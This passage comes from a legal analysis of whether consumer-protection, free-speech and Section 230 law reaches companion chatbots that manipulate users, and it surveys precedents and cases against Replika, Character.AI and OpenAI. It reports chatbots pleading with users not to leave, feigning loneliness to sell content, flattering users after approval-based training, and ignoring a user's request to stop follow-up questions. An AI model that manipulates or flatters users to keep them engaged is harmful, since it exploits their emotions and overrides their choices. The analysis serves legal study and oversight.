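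In *Moody*, the Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online, without regard to any independent standard of content. Chai's published system comes close to that description when it picks a reply, because it scores replies on whether users are likely to write back. MiniMax has specialists judge the quality of its stories, so its choices are more like an editor's. A company that trains purely for engagement may therefore have a weaker speech defence than one with a view about what its characters ought to say.

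If a court treats the output as speech, its First Amendment protection depends partly on whether the message is commercial. The government has wide power to regulate commercial speech, meaning speech that mainly proposes a transaction, and misleading commercial speech has no protection. The notification offering a photo for money would probably count as commercial. "Please don't leave" proposes no transaction, and a court might see it as dialogue in an interactive story. Figueroa's proposal to separate commercial from non-commercial exchanges would make messages easier to classify, but current products mix the two, sometimes in one sentence.

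Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That is a powerful objection to a rule about politically accurate answers, but a weaker one to a case about a hidden price. An unfairness case over a chatbot's response to a user's goodbye carries a different risk, because the FTC would be objecting to the emotional effect of the words, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that target speech for that reason.

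A deception claim would be constitutionally safer for the FTC, but it fits the chatbot's plea badly because the user is not fooled. An unfairness claim fits better but gives the company a stronger free-speech defence. The FTC could reduce this problem by challenging the app's design rather than the chatbot's words. For example, an order could bar the company from selecting replies for their power to delay a user's exit but leave it free to write sad characters. Judge Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia*, allowing product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

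### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. This is why a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. Section 230 applies to civil cases whether the FTC, a state or a private party brings them.

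The Section 230 defence looks weak for text that a chatbot writes itself. Under the statute, anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it, and a companion app's model writes the replies. In a 2023 hearing on another case, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates content does more than select or organise other people's content and so may fall outside the immunity, though his remark was not a ruling. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*, which may indicate that its lawyers doubted the argument.

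The company has a stronger defense when users write the characters. If a hobbyist describes a character as a possessive lover who never lets anyone go, the company can argue that the clinging came from the hobbyist. Section 230 would probably protect the company from liability for hosting that description, but not for the chatbot's plea for a user to stay, which the company's model wrote. The company also can't attribute the timing of the app's notifications to users, since they don't decide when the app sends them.

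## What do earlier cases on manipulative design establish?

Authorities have already applied these laws, or similar ones, to video games, online shops, dating sites and social networks. Most of the older cases concern money that customers did not mean to spend. The recent ones against Meta and TikTok are more about time and attention, which a user also loses when a chatbot sends messages pleading with her not to go to bed.

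| Case | Practice at issue | Result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games, US, 2022 | Buttons that made accidental purchases easy | $245 million in refunds | Settlement |
| Amazon Prime, US, 2025 | Unclear sign-up, obstructed cancellation | $2.5 billion | Settlement, after one ruling against Amazon |
| Match, US, 2025 | Unclear guarantee, obstructed cancellation | $14 million | Settlement, after a ruling in Match's favour on romantic alerts |
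| New Mexico v. Meta, 2026 | False safety claims, exploiting children's inexperience, harm to public health | $942 million | Jury verdict and judge's ruling |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, 2026 | Negligent design | $6 million | Jury verdict, under appeal |
| 47 states v. Meta, 2026 | Addictive design, false safety claims | Up to $17.1 billion | Settlement |
| Epic Games, Netherlands, 2024 | Pressuring children to buy | €1.125 million | Authority's decision |
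| TikTok, Italy, 2024 | Recommending dangerous videos to vulnerable users | €10 million | Authority's decision |
| TikTok, EU, 2026 | Addictive design, "rabbit holes" | Nothing yet | Preliminary findings |

### The weight of a settlement

The four American settlements in the table bind only the companies that signed them and decide no question of law. A company can also settle without admitting wrongdoing. Match "admits no liability", according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025). A company may settle because it expects to lose, but it may also want to avoid the expense and embarrassment of a trial. Meta settled with the states about a week into a trial at which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was expected to testify, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

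Under the FTC Act, the FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has found unlawful in an earlier case against another company, but only if the other company fought that case instead of settling. The FTC therefore couldn't fine Replika's maker simply for ignoring the Epic settlement.

Settlement terms are a poor guide to what a judge would order. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, described Meta's concessions as "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order" in his office's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). He meant it as praise, but a companion company could quote him in court to oppose similar terms.

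Outsiders learn more from verdicts and rulings, because a judge or jury has weighed the evidence. But a jury decides only whether one company broke the law in one case, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other trial judges.

### Charges people did not intend

In its complaint against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, the FTC alleged that players could buy an item by pressing a single button. Some did so by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview the item. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed the charges. The FTC called both practices unfair, and its case did not depend on a false statement by Epic.

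A companion app could cause the same problem with virtual currency. Suppose a user has 50 unspent coins and her companion sends her a blurred photo. If tapping the photo spends the coins immediately, without showing a price or asking her to confirm, the Epic case is a close precedent. If the app first asks whether she wants to spend 50 coins, which cost about €2, the case is a weak precedent, even if the companion has just told her that it is lonely. Epic's customers did not mean to buy anything, whereas the complaint here would be about why the user chose to buy.

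The FTC settled a second case with Epic on the same day, for $275 million. Alongside children's privacy claims, the case included an unfairness claim about Fortnite's default settings. Epic had turned on live voice and text chat by default and matched children with strangers, some of whom bullied and threatened them. Much of the injury was emotional, which is not ordinarily enough for an unfairness claim under the FTC's 1980 letter. The agency was evidently willing to rely on emotional injury when the victims were children and the harassment was serious. Because Epic settled, no judge decided whether the claim was sound.

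In the Amazon case, the FTC challenged the process for cancelling Prime, the company's subscription service. Amazon employees called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. The FTC sued under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law that requires sellers of online subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Days before the trial in September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law during sign-up by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled soon after the trial began, so the court never decided whether the Iliad process was lawful.

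For companion apps, the 2010 law matters most when a subscriber tries to cancel. Much like the Directive, it would probably allow an app to show her one sad message, but not to make her argue with her companion before cancelling.

Amazon also agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime. According to the FTC's announcement, the company can no longer use one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That wording is mild confirm-shaming, and "Please don't leave, I need you!" is a much stronger appeal to the same reluctance to refuse. But Amazon's button was part of an offer for a paid subscription, and the company agreed to drop it in a settlement.

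### Pretended romantic interest

The FTC's 2019 complaint against the dating company Match appears at first to be a close precedent for chatbot notifications that express loneliness and ask the user to pay. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the agency alleged that Match tried to sell subscriptions by sending non-subscribers alerts about "likes" and "favorites" that appeared to come from real users. The FTC said that many of these alerts came from accounts Match had already flagged as probable scammers. It also counted 499,691 subscriptions bought within 24 hours of the buyer receiving an alert about a fraudulent message, over about two years.

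The FTC lost the part of the case about this "fake love" practice, although Chen and Hiniker cite the resulting order as an example of regulators restraining it. In March 2022 Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed the claims about the alerts under Section 230, because the messages behind them came from third parties. The remaining claims concerned a six-month guarantee, the treatment of customers who disputed charges, and a cancellation process that an internal Match presentation called "hard to find, tedious, and confusing", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Kinkeade's final order of August 2025 deals with those three subjects, according to ClassAction.org's *Owner of Match.com, OkCupid, Other Dating Sites Will Pay $14M*.

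The dismissal would not help a companion company much, because its own model writes the notification. The company would get more help from the difference in facts, since Match's customers thought that a person was interested in them, while a Replika user knows that no person is. An authority bringing a companion case would therefore have a better answer to Section 230 than the FTC had against Match, but a weaker claim that anyone was deceived.

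An older and much smaller case comes closer on the first point. In 2014 the FTC alleged that JDI Dating, an English company, sent members messages from its own fake profiles, and that members had to pay before they could reply. The company marked the profiles with a small "VC" symbol, for "Virtual Cupid", which few people were likely to notice or understand. It settled for $616,165. The company had faked the affection, and the FTC did not accept that an obscure label made up for the deception. A companion app whose users all know they are talking to software has a far better defence than JDI had, but that defence would be much weaker if the app's notification looked like a text from a person.

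### Time and attention

Three American cases from 2026 concern products that keep people, mostly children, online for too long.

New Mexico sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act and for public nuisance. In March a jury found against the company on two counts, for making false or misleading statements and for engaging in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience (Fortune, 2026). The second finding matters more for companion chatbots, because taking unfair advantage of someone does not require a lie. That finding would be harder to extend to adults who are lonely but otherwise capable.

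The way the jury reached its penalty would worry any company that sends a great many messages. It found 37,500 violations on each count, according to the legal news service MLex, and set the maximum of $5,000 for each:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million.

By the earlier estimate, an app with a million conversations a day would produce about 40,000 to 90,000 manipulative farewells in that time. If a court treated each as a violation, the app would pass the New Mexico total within two days. But courts have considerable freedom in how they count violations, and a judge might well count users or design decisions instead.

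In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, rejected its Section 230 defence and ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* reports that $420 million of this is for treating young people. Biedscheid also ordered Meta to stop sending overnight push notifications to users under 18 and limited minors to 90 hours a month. The notification ban is the closest an American court has come in these cases to restricting retention nudges.

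But the judge left autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations alone. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he did so because competitors use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would harm the company. A companion company could make the same argument, since manipulative farewells are common among its competitors too, but it would be less persuasive. A social network without a recommendation feed might lose many of its users to rivals, whereas a chatbot that didn't manipulate users into staying would lose about half a minute of conversation per goodbye. The judge's reasoning also concerned the remedy and did not excuse Meta from liability. Meta has said it will appeal.

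In a separate New Mexico case, a judge ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion after a jury found it liable for deceiving users about privacy and content moderation (AP, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The judgment has little bearing on a chatbot's plea for a user to stay, because it rests on what Meta told people about Facebook.

The Los Angeles case is a personal injury suit. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. In March a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, partly to avoid Section 230. The trial judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed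 in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The K.G.M. verdict shows that jurors can accept that an engaging design injured someone, even when scientists disagree about its average effect. The jury did not decide whether the design was an unfair commercial practice. Negligence requires proof that a particular person suffered harm, so a negligence claim suits a companion user who became seriously ill better than one who lost some sleep. A consumer authority can't use this verdict as proof that causing smaller losses is unlawful.

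The multistate consumer protection case against Meta is, on its allegations, the closest American parallel to engagement optimization by companion chatbots. The states alleged that Meta designed its platforms to exploit young users' vulnerabilities, foster compulsive use and maximise their time on the platforms (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta*, 2026). A prosecutor could make much the same allegations against a company that selected chatbot replies because they prolong conversations. Zweifel-Keegan observes in *A view from DC* that attorneys general have already begun to reuse the theory against AI developers.

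The settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether maximising users' time is unfair in itself. The federal judge approved the deal the day the states announced it, at least for the 29 states in her case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Its terms are easier to apply to companion chatbots than its legal theory. Meta must interrupt children after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, limit them to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and silence notifications at night and during school hours. An independent auditor will check for five years whether the measures work. A companion app could adopt all of these terms and still plead with users at the two-hour mark, because the terms were not written for products that can talk.

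All three cases also involve children, which limits how far they support claims by adult users. Courts and juries have long let the law protect children from bargains adults may freely make.

### European decisions

In Europe, too, the firmest decisions concern children. The Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, fined Epic in May 2024 for two practices in Fortnite. The company urged children to buy with phrases such as "Get it now", which breaks a blacklist rule against direct appeals to children. It also used countdown timers that pressed children to decide quickly, even though some of the items stayed on sale after the timer ran out. The ACM treated the timers as contrary to professional diligence. Epic disputed the decision.

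The blacklist rule does not protect adults, but the professional diligence requirement covers them too. A companion that says a photo "disappears in an hour", when it will still be there tomorrow, creates false urgency in roughly the way Fortnite's timers did. The third test case involves a claim of loneliness and no deadline, so an authority would have to extend the ACM's reasoning from false urgency to false need.

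In March 2025 the network of national consumer authorities, coordinated by the Commission, raised similar concerns about Star Stable, an online horse-riding game popular with girls. It objected to direct appeals to children, pressure to buy within a time limit, unclear information about the game's virtual currency and hidden advertising by influencers, and asked the Swedish company behind the game to respond and propose changes. A company can make promises in response to such a challenge without any finding that it broke the law, so the case mainly shows which practices the authorities regard as suspect. At the same time, the authorities published principles on virtual currencies, which would apply more directly to Replika's currency than to anything its characters say.

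Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, has looked more closely at the time people spend. In January 2026 it opened two investigations into Activision Blizzard over the mobile games Diablo Immortal and Call of Duty Mobile. It suspected that the company used in-game messages and push notifications to make people play more often and for longer, and to buy before an offer ended. It called some of these practices potentially aggressive. The same theory would cover a message from a chatbot character meant to keep someone using the app, but opening an investigation establishes only that the AGCM thought the theory worth pursuing.

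In 2024 the AGCM found that TikTok had engaged in an unfair commercial practice. The case arose from the "French scar" challenge, in which teenagers pinched their cheeks until they bruised. The AGCM objected that TikTok had failed to control such videos and that its recommendation system kept showing them to users to increase interaction, time on the platform and advertising revenue. It said this caused "undue conditioning" of users, driving them to use the service more and more. The decision is the best European precedent for treating attention as what a company takes from users, because the AGCM applied the Italian law that implements the Directive, and an authority in another country could therefore cite it against an advertising-funded companion app. The app's company would reply that the danger in the TikTok case came from the videos, and that a character asking users not to leave has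 never physically injured anyone.

The Commission's own case against TikTok is broader but rests on a different law. The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July and "rabbit holes" in November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In February it objected that TikTok's infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The November findings concern a feed that keeps showing people similar videos, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists vulnerable adults as well as minors among those at risk, which makes it more useful here than the cases limited to children.

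Preliminary findings are formal accusations. TikTok rejects them and can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its annual turnover. The duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI reported about 20 million users worldwide in 2025, so even if it counts as a platform, it is probably too small for these duties to apply.

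Two of the Commission's arguments could still transfer to a case under the Directive. Chan reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026) that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. Chai's published method relied on a similar signal, whether the user wrote back, and a user who says goodbye is expressing a wish to stop about as explicitly as possible. Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) that a Commission official told journalists the case was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement.

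The other argument concerns users' ability to protect themselves. The Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button did little to reduce harmful recommendations. The same criticism applies, though less strongly, to a companion company that cites its close button as a safeguard, because closing the app ends the conversation but does not prevent the next plea.

### How near the precedents come to the test cases

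The notification has close precedents in the United States and Europe. JDI Dating charged users to reply to messages of fake affection, the Dutch authority penalised false pressure to buy, and the Epic settlement covers a photo that charges the user before she has agreed to pay. None of these cases settles whether the practice is unfair when an adult sees a clear price, knows that the sender is software, and buys because it sounds lonely.

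No earlier case closely matches a chatbot that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye. Amazon and Match obstructed people who were trying to stop paying, so those cases help only if the chatbot applies this pressure during a cancellation. The AGCM's decision against TikTok supports the view that prolonging use can be unfair, and the states' case against Meta might have tested that view in America if it had reached a verdict. Both concerned feeds that keep supplying videos to people who have not said they want to stop. An authority could argue that overriding an express goodbye is worse, but it would have to admit that a few extra messages take much less time than the hours at stake in those cases.

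No precedent covers the declaration of love. The dating cases depended on customers believing that a real person was interested in them, and the subscriber in the test case does not believe this.

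## What have authorities and courts done about companion chatbots so far?

As of early December 2026, no court or consumer authority appears to have held it unlawful for a chatbot to respond manipulatively when a user says goodbye. Authorities and families have brought many actions against chatbot makers, mostly over children's safety, false claims and personal data. They usually cite engagement tactics to help explain a more serious harm. Arizona went further in October 2026, accusing OpenAI of deceiving consumers by hiding design features that make them dependent.

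| Action | Main subject | Role of engagement tactics | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Replika's maker, 2023–2025 | Data protection | Background | €5 million fine |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2024 | A child's death | Part of the case about defective design | Settlement |
| Advocacy groups' complaint to the FTC about Replika, 2025 | Marketing and design | Part of the charge | No public action |
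| FTC orders to seven companies, 2025 | Chatbots' effects on minors | One of the questions | No known report |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, 2026 | Harm to minors | Part of the charge | No known ruling; company in bankruptcy |
| Florida against OpenAI, 2026 | False safety claims, serious injuries | Part of the charge | No known ruling |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 2026 | False safety claims | A separate charge in Arizona, mostly background elsewhere | No known ruling |
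| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Security and safeguards | Apparently none | Investigation |

### Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and fined it €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing what people told Replika, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking users' ages, although it said minors could not use the app. The 2023 order mentioned risks to emotionally fragile people, but the fine did not depend on how Replika treated them or whether it tried to prolong conversations.

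Data protection law could still restrict pleas to keep chatting that draw on a user's personal information. If a chatbot mentions a user's divorce in such a plea, the company is processing something she confided and needs a legal basis for doing so. An authority could object without proving that the plea made her stay longer.

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its developer, Luka, advertised health benefits it could not support and used testimonials from people who did not exist. They also objected to the chatbot's design, alleging that it sent intimate messages early on so that users would grow attached, and that it offered paid upgrades during emotional or sexual conversations.

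The FTC could test the advertising claims by asking Luka for its evidence. The allegation about dependence was much harder to prove when the groups made it, because the farewell experiments and the four-week trials did not yet exist. The allegation about upgrade offers falls between the two in difficulty because it concerns money, and the offers resemble the third test case. The FTC has announced no case against Luka, but it does not have to act on such complaints and usually keeps its investigations confidential.

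Replika has responded to the general criticism, though not to each allegation. After the farewell audit appeared, a spokesperson told Wired that its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages them to take breaks. An authority could check that claim. In the audit, Replika replied manipulatively to 31% of goodbyes. If the company had used the claim in advertising and the chatbot still behaved that way, the claim might be misleading.

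### The FTC's questions

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they develop and approve characters, and how they make money from user engagement.

The FTC's question about money could produce evidence that outside researchers lack. A company that has measured how a sad goodbye affects session length or renewals may have included the results in its reply. But the companies' replies are not public, and the orders are part of an industry study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency should not hesitate to act if later inquiries found violations.

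No report from the study appears to have come out yet. The FTC took almost four years to finish a similar study of social media and video companies, sending orders in December 2020 and publishing its findings in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would come out in the middle of 2029. It may also say little about the apps with the most manipulative goodbyes, because Character.AI is the only one of the five from the farewell audit whose maker received an order.

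### Character.AI before the bankruptcy

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, about eight months after her son's death. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), she alleged that the company's chatbots fostered an exploitative relationship with a child, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. His attachment to the chatbots was therefore central to her case as a cause of his death, and she did not need to show that prolonging a chat is wrong in itself.

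The court decided little in the case beyond its early ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on private terms. A trial might have revealed internal records about how Character Technologies designed its characters and what it knew about users' attachment to them, which would have interested a consumer authority more than the settlement amount.

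By then the company had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a change it made in late 2025. According to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than its peers'. That is a fair claim, since the company gave up a whole group of users when it could have just made its characters less clingy. The Illinois Attorney General's office objects that the restrictions are voluntary and incomplete, and that a later owner could reverse them. The restrictions also leave adults with the same characters as before.

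In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state alleges that Character.AI's design elicits emotional attachment and blurs the line between simulated and real relationships. It also alleges that children easily get past the age checks and content filters and find sexual material. Kentucky's claim of unlawful conduct rests partly on this attachment, unlike Pennsylvania's suit over chatbots posing as licensed professionals. But the injuries are to minors and include two suicides, so a judge could rule for Kentucky without deciding whether the same design is unfair to an adult who suffers a lesser harm, such as losing an hour's sleep.

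### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court in a notice that any sale had to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The notice reserved the states' right to object later, which many soon did. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that the notice itself is neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale.

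The bankruptcy also makes it harder to assume that companies prolong conversations for profit. The average Character.AI user reportedly spent 93 minutes a day in conversation, but the company still ran out of money. Long conversations are profitable only if enough users see adverts or pay. A regulator who wants to show that a company gained from its chatbot's pleas should therefore look at how much revenue the extra time brought in, as well as how long it lasted.

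For anyone seeking a remedy, the filing has three main consequences.

The bankruptcy filing automatically suspends most claims against the company, including private lawsuits, so a family that has not settled has to seek payment through the bankruptcy court. State cases that enforce consumer or safety laws can continue. A state can still obtain an order against unlawful conduct or have a judge set a penalty, but it cannot collect that penalty outside the bankruptcy.

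There is also little to collect. Giella reports that Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology and intellectual property, and that a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the consumer platform and user data. The New Mexico jury's $375 million penalty against Meta was more than twelve times the two offers combined. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first, and in a liquidation, a penalty that compensates nobody ranks behind ordinary unsecured debts.

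Bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take assets free of claims against the seller, and an order against the old company might not bind the new owner. The new owner would have to obey state consumer law from its first day, but an authority would need new evidence of what the chatbot did under its ownership. The states therefore have the most influence before a sale, while the judge can still attach conditions to it.

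State attorneys general have so far used their influence mainly to protect personal data. Those of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the proposed sale of Character.AI user data, which they say includes the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They argue that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete chats. Character.AI responds that its privacy policy continues to protect users' information and that people can delete their accounts. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to assess any sale. Bids were due by 24 November, with an auction set for 1 December if there were rival bids.

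The states' objections concern privacy, but the same data could also help a chatbot keep people talking. Character.AI's chat histories contain the kind of information Chai used to train its reward model. They also come with risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. If those scores reflect distress, a buyer would know which people were most vulnerable, and could hardly deny knowing it in a case about undue influence. A condition against using the chats to train for engagement would address this, but the states' published demands concentrate on child safety, age checks and privacy.

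### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October, the day of the Character.AI notice, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states' legal theories would apply equally to products sold as companions.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety that it did not deliver. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT helped people plan violence, failed to discourage suicide, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Engagement is a less prominent part of the states' case. They cite some OpenAI models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. In most of the suits, they use this evidence to support the claim that the product was unsafe.

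Arizona's case against OpenAI also includes a separate claim of deception by omission, one of five theories Zweifel-Keegan lists. The state alleges that OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns" such as human-like design and flattery to make users artificially dependent. Arizona's consumer fraud statute bans concealing or omitting a material fact with the intent that others rely on the concealment or omission, and the state does not have to show that anyone was misled.

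It is hard to say what OpenAI hid. ChatGPT's friendly, human-sounding voice is obvious to anyone who uses it. Its flattery is less obvious, because a user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may simply believe it. The reason for the flattery is even harder to see, and Arizona's charge makes most sense as a claim that OpenAI concealed this reason. Under Section 5, the best deception argument against a chatbot's plea was also that the company misleads the user about why she received it.

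In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and explained in a public blog post that users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Arizona can cite the episode to show that OpenAI knew how training on approval affects a model. OpenAI can fairly reply that it fixed the problem and told people about it. Much may depend on whether a blog post counts as telling consumers, most of whom never read it. Chai could make a similar argument about its published training method, but that seems weaker because hardly any Chai users will have read a technical paper from 2023.

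If the court accepts Arizona's theory, it would apply well to companion apps. It would not matter that a Replika user knows the character is software. Arizona would need to show that the company chose the companion's replies for their ability to keep her on the app, and that she would have acted differently had she known this. No public evidence establishes that Replika's replies were chosen this way.

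Arizona also alleges that OpenAI unfairly designed an inherently dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks. Calling the product addictive exposes this claim to the disputes about causation in the research on dependence. Arizona's statute also lets its courts use interpretations of Section 5 as a guide, so OpenAI can argue that the state must prove a substantial injury that users could not reasonably have avoided.

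Montana's privacy law has a more precise rule, though only for minors. A company needs consent before it uses a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of a service, and for a child, that consent must come from a parent or guardian. A daily reward that brings a 15-year-old back to an app is a clear example of such a feature. Montana would not have to prove deception or injury.

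It is less clear whether Montana's rule covers a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The company could argue that a tendency in a model's writing is not a design feature, and that a delay of less than half a minute is hardly significant. Montana could answer that "sustain" describes a plea to stay almost exactly, and that many short delays may add up for a child who talks to a companion every night. Even if Montana is right, the rule requires consent for the feature rather than banning it, and a teenager old enough to consent for herself might tap "agree" without thinking.

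Iowa's suit highlights harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties, and alleges that OpenAI actively tries to attract them. States rarely treat any adults as needing special protection in these cases, and Iowa does so because of their age, not because of loneliness or attachment.

The states filed separately so that local juries could hear the cases, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could stop OpenAI from testing advanced AI until it adopts particular safeguards. Filing separately also puts their legal theories before several judges, who may disagree, so OpenAI could win on the flattery claims in one state and lose on them in another.

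OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company also mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and said it wants industry-wide policies. Break reminders do the opposite of retention nudges, so they are useful evidence that OpenAI does not try to prolong every conversation. But most of the statement concerns teenagers, while Arizona's charge of hidden flattery also covers adults.

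### Florida and the federal demands

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that ChatGPT "feigns human compassion" to gather minors' data, and that minors have become addicted to it. The state's case relies partly on ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI turned on by default and which lets the chatbot refer to earlier conversations. According to Florida, this simulates a personal connection that makes users engage more.

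That argument covers both the helpful and the harmful things a companion does. Memory also lets a chatbot ask how a job interview went, and OpenAI advertised it as making ChatGPT more helpful. The default is the stronger part of Florida's case because people at the company chose it.

Florida's suit contains ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer statute, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Because the suit relies on so many legal theories and alleges such serious injuries, including deaths in mass shootings, a verdict for Florida would not necessarily show that the jury objected to engagement tactics. Other governments have followed. A coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by mid-June, and the company told reporters that it was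 cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). British Columbia sued in September.

The FTC also reportedly sent investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. These are legal orders to produce information for a possible enforcement case, so they are more serious for the companies than the 2025 study. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. No reported question concerns pleas, flattery or time spent in chat, which fits the FTC's current preference for checking what AI companies say about their products. But if OpenAI's marketing promises a chatbot that respects users' time, the FTC could still examine these tactics when it checks that claim.

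### Private suits

Dozens of private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI. In an amended complaint for Allan Brooks, who says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Most such suits seek compensation for serious injuries, mainly through product liability and negligence claims. As is typical, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law bans unfair business practices, but private plaintiffs can sue under it only if they have lost money or property, and they can recover what they paid but not damages for their suffering.

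One private suit alleges conduct quite close to a manipulative farewell. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that Rita Chesterton began asking ChatGPT about herself after her therapist suggested that she might be autistic, and ended up chatting day and night. Her lawyers allege that she repeatedly asked it to stop ending its replies with follow-up questions or suggestions, but that it kept going back to them.

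OpenAI could answer that follow-up questions are often helpful, that models sometimes lose track of instructions in long conversations, and that she was asking for shorter replies, not trying to leave. Still, given her request, OpenAI can't argue that she wanted the chatbot to keep the conversation going. If her lawyers can show from the chat logs how often it ignored her, a court would have better evidence of interference with a user's choice than a general complaint about addiction could provide.

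### The apps nobody has sued

Authorities have mostly pursued well-known companies whose products they link to deaths or serious injuries. That is a sensible way to use limited staff, but none of the actions described above is against PolyBuzz or Talkie, the apps on which researchers found manipulative farewells most often.

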